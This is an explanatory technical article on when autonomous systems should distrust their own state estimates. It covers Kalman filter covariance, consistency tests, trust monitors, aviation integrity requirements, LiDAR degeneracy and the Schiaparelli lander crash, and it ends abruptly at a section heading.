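# When an Autonomous System Cannot Trust Its Own Position or State: Whether to Abstain, and How Abstention Is Specified and Tested

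## What is the difference between estimating a state and trusting the estimate?

Robots, cars, aircraft and spacecraft steer using their own calculations of where they are, how fast they are moving and which way they point. Engineers call these quantities the machine's *state* and the calculated values its *state estimate*. Methods for producing good estimates are old and well understood. The best known, the Kalman filter, was used in Apollo's navigation computer on flights to the Moon, and filters derived from it are still used in aircraft, missiles and mobile robots.

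Estimating a state is a separate problem from deciding whether to act on the estimate. Aviation has worked on the second problem under the name *integrity*. Navipedia's *Integrity* (2011), an article in the European Space Agency's encyclopedia of satellite navigation, defines integrity as a measure of how far users can trust the information a navigation system provides, including its ability to warn them in time when they should stop relying on it.

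### How a machine estimates its state

Li (2026), in *State Estimation*, gives two reasons for estimating a system's state: sensors are noisy, and many measure only part of what matters. For example, a satellite receiver gives a vehicle's position but not its heading.

Estimators commonly alternate between predicting from motion and correcting with measurements. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot in a hallway that starts at about the 2 m mark and commands a move of 0.5 m. Its wheels slip, so the true movement varies around 0.5 m with a standard deviation of 0.1 m. The prediction puts the robot at 2.5 m, with more uncertainty than before. A range sensor with a standard deviation of 0.05 m then measures 2.4 m to the next door. The map also puts the door about 2.4 m from the predicted position, so prediction and measurement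 agree, and the range of likely positions narrows around 2.5 m.

The Kalman filter carries out this cycle with an estimate and a *covariance*, which is the estimator's own report of how large its errors are likely to be and how they vary together. For a single quantity the covariance is just the variance, the square of the standard deviation. Chiani, Petris and Win (2026), in *A simple derivation of the Kalman filter*, write the correction as

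$$\hat{x}' = \hat{x}'_{\text{no-data}} + K\,(z - H\hat{x}'_{\text{no-data}})$$

Here $\hat{x}'_{\text{no-data}}$ is the prediction, $z$ is the measurement, and $H$ converts a state into the measurement we would expect from it. The gain $K$ sets how far the measurement shifts the estimate. In the hallway, if we treat the starting point as exact and convert the range reading to a position, the gain is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.0025) = 0.8, and the corrected estimate has a standard deviation of about 4.5 cm.

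If the sensor had instead given 1.4 m, which would place the robot at 3.5 m, a plain filter would move the estimate to 3.3 m and report the same uncertainty of 4.5 cm. The reading would disagree with the prediction by a full metre, where the settings imply a typical disagreement of 11 cm. The reported uncertainty would not change because the covariance formula, $P' = (I - KH)P'_{\text{no-data}}$, does not contain the reading $z$. It depends on the model and on the noise settings, which engineers usually tune by trial. Many real filters add a test that rejects such a reading, but that test is already a judgement about trust.

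### The error that the system cannot measure

The error is the true state minus the estimate:

$$e = x - \hat{x}$$

The covariance describes how an estimate's errors are spread, so it does not give the error at a particular moment. When the reported standard deviation is 5 cm, the actual error could be 1 cm or, if the noise settings are wrong, 4 m.

A running system cannot compute its estimation error $e$ because it does not have the true state $x$. A better sensor makes the error smaller, but it still gives the machine only an estimate, $\hat{x}$. Engineers can evaluate $e$ in an experiment or afterwards, when they have a sufficiently accurate reference (Yan, Song and colleagues, 2026, *Integrity and Credibility in Navigation*). *Beyond Dead Reckoning* (2026), a paper on locating vehicles in road tunnels, accordingly uses independent ground truth only for offline calibration and audit. Roturier,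 Chatre and Ventura-Traveset (2006) explain in *The SBAS Integrity Concept Standardised by ICAO* that aviation standards define a failure by the true position error, so the designer of a ground system can test for it but a receiver in flight cannot.

### Two questions with separate evidence

Estimating a position and deciding whether to act on the estimate require different evidence. *Advanced RAIM*, a Stanford chapter on how aircraft receivers check satellite signals against each other, illustrates this with two instruments that measure the same position, each with a standard deviation of 1. One gives 0 and the other gives 10. The best estimate is their average, 5, and the usual formula gives it a standard deviation of about 0.7 regardless of the readings. But the difference between two healthy instruments' readings would have a standard deviation of only 1.4, and these readings differ by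 10, about seven times as much.

So the same two readings give a position estimate and a strong reason not to use it. The estimate is their average, and the warning comes from their difference. The true position cancels out of that difference, so a system can have evidence about whether to trust its estimate without ever learning $x$. But if both instruments were wrong by the same amount, their difference would not reveal the error. Any such check depends on assumptions about which faults can happen together.

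A *trust monitor* judges whether the system may use an estimate, and it need not work like the estimator. In *When Your State Estimator Has Lost The Plot*, Lanegger, Oleynikova and colleagues (2026) built a drone trust monitor that treats the estimator as a black box. It measures only how much rapid fluctuation the recent velocity estimates contain, since a failing estimator tends to produce more. The monitor and estimator can also be in separate software layers. In *Incremental-Smoothing-Based ARAIM Protection Levels* (2026), a paper on satellite positioning in cities, the receiver always supplies its navigation state, while another layer labels that state NORMAL, WARNING or ALERT. A user with a looser tolerance could keep using a position that a stricter user has to refuse.

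A good average record does not show that a system's estimates can be trusted. According to Navipedia, civil aviation tends to specify accuracy at the 95th percentile of errors, while integrity requirements refer to percentiles between 99.999% and 99.9999999%. A system can be very accurate at the 95th percentile even if the size of its rarest errors is unknown.

### The corridor robot

A warehouse robot drives at 1 m/s down a featureless corridor 40 m long. It estimates how far it has travelled by counting wheel turns (*wheel odometry*), with a standard error of 2% of the distance. Its estimated position along the corridor must be within 0.5 m of its true position.

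The standard error is 0.2 m after 10 m, 0.5 m after 25 m and 0.8 m after 40 m. If the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, the robot has about a 1% chance of being more than 0.5 m out at 10 m, 32% at 25 m and 53% at 40 m. As *Degeneracy-Orthogonal Geometric Constraints for LiDAR SLAM* (2026) explains, a laser scanner can use the walls to fix the robot's sideways position, but matching one scan to the next cannot measure forward movement because the walls look the same all the way along. In Li's terms, the robot's forward position is observable but uncertain as long as the wheels supply a distance, and would be unobservable with the laser alone.

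Real corridors can produce much larger errors than this. In *Learning Wheel Motion Uncertainty for Degeneracy-Aware LiDAR-Inertial Odometry on Quadrupedal Wheel-Legged Robots* (2026), a robot with wheels on its legs drove along a corridor where about 61% of the usable laser frames left at least one direction poorly determined. With a learned model of wheel uncertainty and a limit on corrections in the weak directions, the end-to-end error was 0.198 m. The error was 12.042 m for a version with a fixed wheel covariance and 15.084 m for the learned version without the limit. This was a single run, but it suggests that the error can depend heavily on how an estimator weighs its sensors.

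### When a wrong estimate becomes hazardous

The 0.5 m figure is the robot's *alert limit*, the largest error at which a system may still use the estimate for a given task. Because the limit depends on the task, the same estimate can be good enough for one task but not for another at the same moment. The robot hardly needs its forward position to drive straight down the middle of the corridor, but it does need it to stop at a particular mark.

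The *time to alert* is the longest permitted delay between the error passing the alert limit and an effective warning. The requirements of the International Civil Aviation Organization, as Roturier and colleagues set them out, show how both figures tighten as an aircraft nears the ground:

| Operation | Horizontal alert limit | Vertical alert limit | Time to alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| En route (loosest case) | 4 nautical miles (7.4 km) | none | 5 minutes |
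| En route, terminal area | 1 nautical mile (1.9 km) | none | 15 seconds |
| Non-precision approach | 0.3 nautical miles (560 m) | none | 10 seconds |
| Approach with vertical guidance, type II | 40 m | 20 m | 6 seconds |
| Category I precision approach | 40 m | 10–15 m | 6 seconds |

Cars need even tighter limits. *GNSS Integrity for Autonomous Driving*, a Cambridge Wireless article by a director at the positioning company u-blox, puts the limit for identifying a car's lane at around 1 m, measured across the road.

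*Hazardous misleading information* is an estimate in use while its error exceeds the alert limit and no warning has arrived in time. Yan and colleagues define integrity risk as the probability of this event during a specified operation, and the requirement caps that probability:

$$\Pr(\text{declared available, } |e| > \text{AL, no effective warning within TTA}) \le IR_{\text{req}}$$

AL is the alert limit, TTA is the time to alert, and $IR_{\text{req}}$ is the allowed risk. For LPV-200, a satellite-guided landing approach, *Advanced RAIM* gives alert limits of 35 m vertically and 40 m horizontally, a time to alert of 6 seconds, and an allowed risk of 2 in 10 million per approach. The joint EU–US *ARAIM milestone 2 report* also requires a warning to the pilot within six seconds. Six seconds would be a long time to alert for the corridor robot, which travels 6 m in that time.

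Usage varies. Navipedia leaves the delay out of its definition of hazardously misleading information and covers it under a separate term, *integrity failure*. It also describes how a receiver, which cannot test $e$ directly, instead compares the alert limit with a *protection level*, a computed bound that the unknown error exceeds only with a stated small probability.

### Accuracy, credibility and integrity

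Yan and colleagues argue that judging a navigation system by its outcomes conflates realised accuracy (how large the error actually was), credibility (whether the evidence and modelling behind an uncertainty report justify it) and integrity (whether hazardous use without a warning is rare enough for this operation). Their paper is conceptual, with three hypothetical scenarios and no experiments. The scenarios apply easily to the corridor.

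In one case, the positioning error grows, but the system increases its reported uncertainty based on evidence and withdraws the position with a timely warning. For example, a robot might be 0.7 m off after travelling 30 m, but its reported standard deviation has risen to 0.6 m and the trust monitor has already stopped it from using the position. The accuracy is poor, but the report can still be credible, and no hazardous misleading information has occurred.

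The error can also be small while the reported uncertainty is wrong. This can happen when the system ignores a dependence between its sensors, which makes its covariance systematically too small. Suppose the robot averages the readings of two odometers, each with a 2% error, and reports an error of 1.4% because it treats their errors as independent. If a slippery floor causes the same error in both, averaging removes none of it and the true figure is still 2%. After 10 m the robot may happen to be only 3 cm out, so an observer would not notice a problem. Comparing many runs against an independent reference would still show that the reported uncertainty is too low.

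In the remaining scenario, the hazardous event happens: the error exceeds the alert limit, the system still declares the position available, and no effective warning arrives in time. The cause may be a fault the designers left out, a dependence they got wrong, or chance, since a requirement of 2 in 10 million allows some failures. Yan and colleagues conclude that the event should be investigated but does not by itself prove that the risk exceeds the requirement. That is correct, but the event is stronger evidence of excess risk when fewer approaches have been flown. If it occurred within the first thousand approaches, the chance of seeing it in a system that met the requirement would be at most about 1 in 5,000, and investigators would have good reason to suspect the model first.

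A credible estimate can still be unusable. If the robot reaches the end of the corridor and reports a standard deviation of 0.8 m, that figure may be exactly right, but the position is too uncertain for a task with a 0.5 m limit. A satisfactory integrity calculation also guarantees little if it relies on an understated variance.

### Acting on the judgement

*Abstention* means not acting on a state estimate that the monitor has flagged as untrustworthy. The *fallback* is what the system does instead. For example, the corridor robot might stop, or creep forward until its laser detects the end wall.

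A *latch* keeps a failsafe active after its trigger has cleared, until a defined release condition is met. Without one, a robot could stop and start repeatedly when its monitor's reading hovers around the threshold.

A *false alarm* is an abstention when the estimate was good enough to use. A *missed detection* is continued use of an estimate that the system should not have trusted. Both depend on $e$, so the robot cannot count them while it is running, and engineers need a reference or a substitute for one. Lanegger and colleagues had no reliable ground truth outdoors, so they labelled most of their drone's failures by comparing three estimators with one another. Against those labels, their monitor caught 51–58% of failures, depending on the estimator, and 60–84% of its alarms were correct. *Advanced RAIM* notes that a lower threshold detects smaller faults but also trips more often when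 nothing is wrong.

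## Why is the estimator's own confidence not enough?

The simplest trust monitor would read only the estimator's covariance, which works only if the reported uncertainty matches the errors the robot actually makes. Such a monitor would stop the corridor robot whenever twice its reported standard deviation passed 0.5 m. In many current estimators the reported uncertainty does not match the actual errors, usually because it is too small. Engineers call an estimator that understates its uncertainty *overconfident*.

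### Comparing reported uncertainty with real errors

The standard measure of overconfidence is the *normalised estimation error squared*, or NEES:

$$\text{NEES} = e^{T} P^{-1} e$$

Here $e$ is the error and $P$ is the covariance. For a single quantity, NEES is the squared error divided by the reported variance. An error of 2 cm gives a NEES of 1 if the reported standard deviation is 2 cm, and 100 if it is 2 mm. If the errors follow a bell curve with covariance $P$, NEES follows a chi-squared distribution whose average is the number of quantities estimated, such as 3 for a position or 6 for a position and orientation together. Some papers divide NEES by that number, which makes the ideal value 1.

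Testers usually run many simulations and check whether the average NEES falls between a lower and an upper limit, as *Weak in the NEES?* (2018) describes. An average below the lower limit means the covariance is larger than it needs to be. Engineers can compute NEES only in simulation or with an external reference system, because it requires the true state (*Kalman Filter Auto-tuning through Enforcing Chi-Squared Normalized Error Distributions with Bayesian Optimization*, 2023).

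Rønning, Saqib and Wąsowski (2026), in *You Should Be Properly Scoring Your Odometry*, checked four filters that estimate motion from laser scans, using 67 recordings. The filters reported covariances that were 2 to 7 orders of magnitude too small. On 12 recordings in easy surroundings, Fast-LIO2, a popular filter, had a typical error of 9 cm, which would not worry most users. But its reported variance was too small by a factor of about 5,600, so its standard deviation was about 75 times too small. The region that should have contained the true position 90% of the time almost never did. In the worst case, in an urban tunnel, a filter reported an uncertainty of centimetres while its error was on the scale of kilometres.

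The reference positions have errors too, so a filter that reports an uncertainty of millimetres could look overconfident because the reference is a few centimetres off. Rønning and colleagues therefore also compared the filters with each other. If two estimates differ by much more than both covariances allow, at least one covariance is too small, provided that the two errors do not tend to go in opposite directions. On the easy recordings, this test still found variances too small by a factor of roughly 180 to 330. Agreement between two filters does not show that their covariances are right, because the filters can share an error, just as two odometers can both be wrong when wheels slip on the same floor.

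### How a covariance becomes too small

An estimator's confidence can be misleading partly because of how engineers choose its noise settings. Lanegger and colleagues explain that sensor errors are often neither well known nor bell-shaped, so engineers adjust the settings until the robot performs well. The settings then control how much weight each sensor gets, but they no longer describe how wrong each sensor is likely to be. As a result, the covariance the estimator computes from them doesn't describe how wrong its estimate is likely to be.

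Ignored correlation can do much more damage. In the laser filters that Rønning and colleagues studied, the information added by a scan of $N$ matched points is

$$\mathcal{J} = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N} n_i n_i^{T}$$

where $\sigma$ is the noise setting for one point and $n_i$ is a unit vector perpendicular to the surface at that point. Fast-LIO2 uses $\sigma^2$ = 0.001 m², or about 3 cm per point, and matches about 5,700 points in a scan. If the points' errors were independent, averaging would cut the uncertainty to about 0.7 mm in each direction. But a timing offset, a calibration error or a drifting map shifts all the points together, and no number of points averages that out. To match the errors on one track, the filter would have had to count each scan as one or two independent points.

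A bad fit between scan and map moves the estimate but does not increase the covariance, as with the plain filter in the hallway. When Rønning and colleagues changed the settings so that the filters reported smaller covariances, the actual errors generally stayed the same.

The map causes a related problem. A robot that builds a map while moving places each wall using its own position estimate. If that estimate is 10 cm off, the wall is mapped 10 cm off, and later measurements against it will confirm the wrong position. Many filters nevertheless treat the map as exact. *Consistent and Efficient MSCKF-based LiDAR-Inertial Odometry* (Zhu, Zhao et al., 2026) compares such filters with a new one that keeps no global map and uses only constraints between recent scans. Over 20 simulated runs, the new filter and VoxelMap both had a position error of 0.22% of the distance travelled. The average NEES,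 which should be about 6 when a filter's reported uncertainty matches its actual errors, was 6.7 for the new filter and about 1,060,000 for VoxelMap.

A filter that is nearly ideal in simulation can be badly overconfident on a real machine. On real drone flights, the new filter's NEES ranged from about 260 to 4,100, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to leftover calibration errors, imperfect timing and unusual sensor noise. The map-based filters did much worse, with NEES in the millions or higher.

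*Linearisation* is another cause. The Kalman filter assumes linear equations, so practical versions replace each curved relationship with a straight-line approximation at the current estimate. A camera combined with inertial sensors, which measure rotation and acceleration, can determine changes in heading but not absolute heading. Approximations made at slightly different estimates are inconsistent with each other, and the combined equations can wrongly imply that the measurements determine absolute heading. The filter then shrinks its covariance for absolute heading, although the measurements contain no information about it. *An EKF-SLAM algorithm with consistency properties* (2015) identifies this as a typical source of overconfidence.

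Researchers have largely repaired that fault in simulation. In 1,000 simulated runs reported in *T-ESKF* (2025), the standard filter was the only one whose average NEES did not approach the ideal value. *Unobservable Subspace Evolution and Alignment for Consistent Visual-Inertial Navigation* (2025) likewise found that the standard filter's errors exceeded its own three-standard-deviation bounds, while a reformulated filter matched the expected distribution well. But this repair would not fix the laser filters, which Rønning and colleagues found to be far too confident after a single update, before linearisation errors had time to build up.

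Sensor biases can hide an error completely. A bias is a slowly changing offset in a sensor's readings, and many estimators calculate it along with the position. When something unexpected disturbs the measurements, the estimator can adjust the bias until they fit again. The remaining disagreements are then small and the covariance looks normal, but the position is wrong. Lanegger and colleagues call the biases a "dumping ground" for uncertainty. They provoked such a failure in RoVIO, a camera-based estimator, by flying a drone fast and towards blank surfaces. On two of the three axes, the true position went outside the reported three-standard-deviation range.

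Leaving such quantities out of the estimate is not safe either. *Observability Analysis and Online Calibration of Visual-Inertial-Wheel Odometry for 4WIS4WID Mobile Robots* (2026) simulated a robot with four independently steered wheels. The average NEES, ideally 6, was 3.56 when the filter calibrated the wheels and sensors during the drive and 10.39 when it did not. Without that calibration, the covariance had no term for the remaining calibration error.

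### The check a running system can make

A running system can compare each measurement with its prediction. The difference is the *innovation*, $v = z - H\hat{x}'_{\text{no-data}}$, and the filter also predicts the covariance $S$ of that difference. The *normalised innovation squared*, or NIS, is

$$\text{NIS} = v^{T} S^{-1} v$$

NIS has the same form as NEES but does not need the true state. If the filter's assumptions hold, NIS follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as the measurement has components. The faulty range reading in the hallway, a metre from the filter's prediction, has a NIS of 80. The 95% limit for one component is 3.84, so the test would reject the reading.

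Suppose the corridor robot also receives radio position fixes, each with one component along the corridor and one across it. The filter expects innovations with a standard deviation of 0.2 m along and 0.1 m across, with no correlation between them:

$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 0.04 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.01 \end{pmatrix}$$

A fix that differs from the prediction by 0.3 m along and 0.1 m across has

$$\text{NIS} = \frac{0.3^2}{0.04} + \frac{0.1^2}{0.01} = 2.25 + 1 = 3.25$$

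The 95% limit for two components is 5.99, so the robot accepts the fix. If the difference along the corridor were 0.5 m, NIS would be 6.25 + 1 = 7.25, and the robot would reject the fix. Even a healthy system fails this test on 5% of readings.

Now suppose the radio system develops a fault that pushes its fixes forward by 2 cm every second. Fixes arrive ten times a second, so each is only 2 mm further out than the last. If the filter's gain along the corridor is 0.05, each fix moves the estimate by 5% of the disagreement between them. The estimate follows the drifting fixes and settles about 4 cm behind them, because the average innovation under a steady drift is 2 mm / 0.05 = 4 cm. This adds only 0.04²/0.04 = 0.04 to the NIS, which averages 2 in a healthy system, and raises the chance of rejecting any one fix from 5% to about 5.3%.

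After 30 seconds the fixes are off by 60 cm and the estimate is off by about 56 cm, which is beyond the robot's limit. The filter still reports a standard deviation of about 4 cm. The test has missed the error because the estimate and the measurement have moved together, and the innovation is only the difference between them.

*Fault-Tolerant Spacecraft Attitude Determination using State Estimation Techniques* (2025) proposes a moving average of NIS to catch slow drifts, and *Kalman Filter Meets Subjective Logic* (2020) gives the limits for such an average. This would not be enough in the corridor. Without drift, the NIS values over 300 fixes should add up to about 600, give or take 35, and the drift adds only 12. Averaging the innovations themselves works better, because squaring removes their direction. Their average over 300 fixes should be within about 1.2 cm of zero, so the drift's 4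 cm shift stands out, but by then the robot has already passed its limit. A drift a quarter as fast would take about 100 seconds to build up the same error and would shift the average by 1 cm, which is hard to tell from chance even after 1,000 fixes.

If the filter also estimates a wheel bias, it can attribute the drift to the wheels, and the average innovation can return to zero. Laser filters can miss errors in a similar way, since they compare each scan with a map that may contain the same error. In one test, Rønning and colleagues added a term for errors shared by a whole scan. That term had to be 1.1 m to explain the filter's real errors, while the innovations indicated only 4 mm.

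### A field that rewards accuracy

*The SLAM Confidence Trap* (Sansoni and Tosetti, 2025) blames the way the field measures success for researchers' continuing to publish estimators with such poor covariances. In SLAM (simultaneous localisation and mapping), a robot builds a map and finds its place on it. Early systems kept a full covariance for the robot and every landmark. Later ones treated the problem as fitting a large network of positions, often with weights that worked well in practice but had little statistical justification. Two influential benchmarks released in 2012 then made trajectory error the standard score, and chi-squared tests of consistency became rare.

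This is a position paper, and its main quantitative evidence is a count of how often publications mention terms such as "uncertainty". A falling share of mentions does not show that the covariances got worse. But the results of Zhu and colleagues support the complaint about scoring. Their filter and VoxelMap would look equally good in a table of position errors from simulation, though the NEES of one is about 160,000 times that of the other. Sansoni and Tosetti also note that an earlier method, iSAM, could recover exact covariances in real time, so limited computing power does not fully explain the neglect.

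They want consistent uncertainty to become a primary measure of success. NEES alone would be a poor target, since a team could improve an overconfident filter's score by inflating its covariance. Rønning and colleagues recommend scores that penalize both overconfidence and inflated covariance, such as the negative logarithm of the probability density the estimator assigned to the true position. Lower scores are better. For an error of 2 cm, a reported standard deviation of 2 cm scores 2.1 and one of 2 mm scores 49. By the same formula, one of 20 cm scores 3.9.

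### Looking for signs of failure in the output

The drone monitor that Lanegger and colleagues built checks for rapid fluctuation in the velocity estimates instead of using the estimator's covariance, which one of the estimators they tested, DLIO, does not report. When an estimator combines inertial sensors with a camera, laser or radar, its estimates fluctuate rapidly if the sensors disagree. The monitor calculates how much of the variation in the last second of velocity estimates occurs at each frequency. It ignores everything below a cut-off frequency, because slow variation mostly comes from the drone's own motion, and raises an alarm when the power above the cut-off passes a threshold.

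They tested this on 23 minutes of outdoor flight with three estimators running on one drone. These are the results with the cut-off tuned for each estimator:

| Estimator | Main sensor | Cut-off | Failures detected | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLIO | Laser scanner | 25 Hz | 58% | 84% |
| RoVIO | Camera | 10 Hz | 60% | 71% |
| RIO | Radar | 25 Hz | 51% | 61% |

In the abstract, the detection range is 51–58%, slightly below the table's figure for RoVIO. A single cut-off of 4 Hz for all three caught about half of the failures, and 78% of alarms were correct. The monitor can be tuned without examples of failure. With a threshold that only 1.5% of healthy data exceeded, it caught 56.5% of DLIO's failures, and 86% of its alarms were correct.

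The labels behind these figures are weak. Lanegger and colleagues split the flights into 0.1-second windows and compared the three velocity estimates in each. If two agreed to within 0.2 m/s, they labelled both healthy, and if the third differed from both by more than that, they labelled it faulty. Where several estimators had clearly drifted, they labelled the data by hand. This produced about 17 minutes of healthy data and only 1.5 minutes of faulty data.

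If two estimators went wrong together, they would therefore count as healthy, and a correct third one would count as faulty. It is also hard to tell exactly when a failure starts, as Lanegger and colleagues acknowledge. The 0.2 m/s tolerance is loose for some tasks. An estimator with a steady velocity error of 0.1 m/s could pass as healthy, yet it would put the corridor robot beyond its limit in five seconds.

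On a separate flight with a proper reference, the monitor classified 85% of the data correctly. That figure means little unless we know how much of the flight was faulty. On the main dataset, for example, a monitor that never raised an alarm would be right about 92% of the time.

The method is worst at detecting smooth drift, which adds little high-frequency variation. RoVIO tended to fail this way, and the monitor detected only 45% of its failures when the threshold was set from healthy data alone. NIS is also weak at detecting slow drift, so running both checks would still miss some of these failures. The monitor is more useful for sudden failures, especially in an estimator that reports no covariance.

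### Checking the input instead

A system can also check whether its sensor data resembles the data it was designed to handle. This check matters most for neural networks, which can give high-confidence answers for inputs unlike their training data. Researchers call such inputs *out-of-distribution*.

Pohland and Tomlin (2024), in *Competency-Aware Planning for Probabilistically Safe Navigation Under Perception Uncertainty*, built a check of this kind called PaRCE. It judges a network that classifies images of terrain. A second network, an autoencoder, learns to compress the same training images and rebuild them. It rebuilds familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the *reconstruction error* indicates how unfamiliar an image is. PaRCE then estimates a lower bound on the chance that the classification is right:

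$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{image}) \ge P(\text{correct} \mid \text{image, familiar}) \times P(\text{familiar} \mid \text{image})$$

The first factor comes from the classifier and the second from the reconstruction error. Another version hides one part of the image at a time and measures how well a network fills it in, which shows where the unfamiliar object is.

When each method's threshold was set to catch 95% of unfamiliar images, the classifier's own confidence also flagged every familiar image that the classifier had got right. The best existing method tested flagged 37% of those familiar images, and PaRCE flagged 8%. PaRCE was less effective at finding mistakes on familiar images. To catch 95% of those mistakes, it flagged 59% of the correct answers, compared with 28% for a group of networks that vote.

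Pohland and Tomlin then drove a simulated lunar vehicle past astronauts and equipment that its classifier had never seen, running 50 trials for each planner. Without PaRCE, the vehicle collided in 70% of trials. When it backed up and turned whenever the whole image scored badly, collisions fell to 4%, but it ran out of time in 90% of trials. Adding the regional scores let it choose paths around unfamiliar objects, and it reached every goal while still colliding in only 4% of trials.

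PaRCE scores images rather than positions, so it could not replace a monitor for the corridor robot. After the robot had spent a few weeks in the warehouse, the corridor would look entirely familiar, even though its walls don't show how far along it the robot has travelled. A new poster might lower the score while the wheel odometry was working perfectly.

### A lander that calculated it was underground

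A system can reject a physically impossible state without a familiarity score or a good covariance. The European Space Agency's Schiaparelli lander, which crashed on Mars on 19 October 2016, did not check whether its altitude estimate was physically possible. *EXOMARS 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017) reports the findings of the agency's inquiry.

When the parachute inflated, the lander swung faster than its inertial unit could measure. The unit correctly raised a flag when its reading reached the maximum. While the flag was set, the software assumed that the lander was turning steadily at that maximum rate, though it was swinging back and forth. By the end, the estimated attitude was wrong by about 165 degrees, so the software calculated that the lander was almost upside down.

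This did not matter until the radar came on. The radar, which was working properly, measured the distance to the ground along the lander's axis, and the software multiplied that distance by the cosine of the estimated tilt to get the altitude. The cosine of 165 degrees is about −0.97, so a distance of 4 km would become an altitude of about −3.9 km.

The software did detect that the radar's measurements disagreed with the inertial unit's, and the disagreement lasted more than five seconds. The designers had assumed that any such disagreement would be the radar's fault. They had also reasoned that the lander could not land without its radar, so after the time limit passed, the software used the radar data anyway, together with the wrong attitude estimate.

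The lander then released its parachute because its calculated altitude was below the release height. It fired its thrusters for 3 seconds instead of the planned 30, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed*, then fell from about 3.7 km and hit the surface at about 150 m/s.

The inquiry board found several causes, including a poor model of the parachute's motion. The saturation flag also stayed set for longer than the 15 milliseconds the engineers expected, and the board thought the landing would probably have succeeded if it had cleared in that time. But the board also criticised the lack of sanity checks. An altitude cannot be negative or change from 3.7 km to a negative value in one second. The board believed the lander might still have landed after the attitude error by using the radar to work out its tilt.

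A simple check on the sign of the altitude would have caught this error, but it would miss many others. If the attitude estimate had been wrong by 60 degrees, the lander at 3.7 km would have calculated an altitude of 1.85 km, which is wrong but possible. Catching that error would have required comparing the result with something else, such as the altitude expected at that point in the descent, a comparison the board also recommended.

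## When does a scene leave the state undetermined, and can the system tell?

A state is *observable* if the available measurements are enough to determine it, and *unobservable* if a different state would produce exactly the same measurements. No filter can tell two such states apart.

Observability depends on the sensors as well as the place. For example, the corridor robot's forward position is observable with wheel odometry but not with the laser alone. Engineers call a scene *degenerate* for a sensor when the scene leaves at least one direction of movement undetermined.

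Real corridors have door frames, pipes and uneven plaster, so a system rarely has exactly zero information about its position along them. It has to work out whether the little information it has is real.

### The corridor as a matrix

A laser return gives the distance to a small patch of wall. This distance constrains the robot's position only along the patch's *normal*, the direction perpendicular to the surface, because moving parallel to the wall does not change the distance. The laser filters' information matrix, $\mathcal{J} = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum n_i n_i^{T}$, adds up these constraints.

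Let the first coordinate run along the corridor and the second across it. The normals of the side walls are (0, 1) and (0, −1). For 1,000 returns, each with a noise of 3 cm, the matrix is

$$\mathcal{J} = \frac{1}{0.0009}\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1000 \end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1{,}110{,}000 \end{pmatrix}$$

If the errors are independent, the standard deviation in each direction is one over the square root of that direction's entry. Across the corridor, it is just under 1 mm. Along the corridor, the entry is zero, so the laser puts no limit on the standard deviation.

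Now suppose the robot approaches a door frame that sticks out a few centimetres from the wall. The edge of the frame faces back along the corridor, so its normal is (−1, 0), and each return from it adds to the entry that was zero:

| Returns from the frame | Entry along the corridor (per m²) | Standard deviation along the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no limit |
| 1 | 1,111 | 3.0 cm |
| 5 | 5,556 | 1.3 cm |
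| 20 | 22,222 | 0.7 cm |

By this calculation, one door-frame return is enough to bring the robot well within its 0.5 m limit, so small errors in the normals can produce a false result. The software estimates each normal from neighbouring points, and noise in those points tilts it slightly. If a typical tilt is 2° towards the corridor's axis, each wall return contributes sin² 2°, or about 0.0012, of what a door-frame return does. A thousand wall returns therefore count as much as 1.2 real door-frame returns. The matrix for an empty corridor would then imply a forward position accurate to 2.7 cm, although the laser has measured nothing in that direction.

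*Probabilistic Degeneracy Detection for Point-to-Plane Error Minimization* (Hatleskog and Alexis, 2024) calls this spurious information. It shows that when the true information in a direction is zero, the correction the software computes there is entirely noise.

### Eigenvalues and thresholds

The zero in the matrix is easy to see only because the axes line up with the corridor. If the robot's axes were at 30° to it, a wall return would contribute

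$$n n^{T} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.25 & 0.43 \\ 0.43 & 0.75 \end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix has no zero entry, but its *eigenvalues* are still 0 and 1. The eigenvalues give the amount of information along a set of perpendicular directions, the *eigenvectors*. One eigenvector always points in the direction with the least information, which here is along the corridor.

A robot moving in three dimensions must determine six quantities, three for position and three for orientation. Many laser systems estimate them with *iterative closest point* (ICP), which pairs each return with the nearest surface in the map, shifts and turns the scan to reduce the distances, and repeats. A return at position $p$ with surface normal $n$ contributes the six-component vector $(p \times n,\; n)$. Summing the outer product of each vector with itself gives the *Hessian* of the matching problem, a six-dimensional version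 of the information matrix without the factor $1/\sigma^2$.

In 2016, Ji Zhang and colleagues published the standard way to detect degeneracy from this matrix. As *X-ICP* (Tuna, Nubert and colleagues, 2022) describes it, the software computes the eigenvalues and marks a direction as degenerate if its eigenvalue is below a threshold. It applies the ICP correction only in the other directions, and in a marked direction it keeps the initial guess, which usually comes from odometry. The software therefore abstains only in the degenerate directions. The corridor robot would stop using its laser for forward position but still use it for sideways position and heading.

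The threshold is hard to choose because the smallest eigenvalue grows with the number of returns. Without the factor $1/\sigma^2$, it is 1.2 in the empty corridor from noise alone, and five returns from a door frame raise it to 6.2. A threshold of 4 would separate the two cases. But a scanner with ten times as many returns would get 12 from the empty walls, which would then count as informative under the same threshold.

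Tuna and colleagues saw this happen in Seemühle, an abandoned mine in Switzerland with a long, smooth tunnel. With the threshold set to 120, the 2016 method detected degeneracy in the tunnel when the robot used a 16-beam scanner but not when it used a 128-beam one. The robot still finished the second run without much drift, so the missed detection did no obvious harm.

Hatleskog and Alexis had to keep changing the threshold when they ran the 2016 method for comparison:

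| Place | Scanner and field of view | Threshold | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction site | 16-beam, 180° | 24 | Visible drift |
| Seemühle mine | 16-beam, 360° | 48, doubled for the wider view | Average error of 0.57 m |
| Seemühle mine, tuned on that recording | 16-beam, 360° | 150 | No obvious difference from their own method |
| Cylindrical tank | 64-beam, 180° | 0, which turns detection off | Visible drift, but other thresholds were worse |
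| 500 m bicycle tunnel | 128-beam, 360° | 123 | Tunnel about 110 m too short |

The good result in the mine came from tuning on the recording itself, which a robot entering a new tunnel can't do. Some systems instead use the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest. In the corridor, the number of returns would cancel out of this ratio, but noise in the normals would still affect it.

### Measuring information against noise

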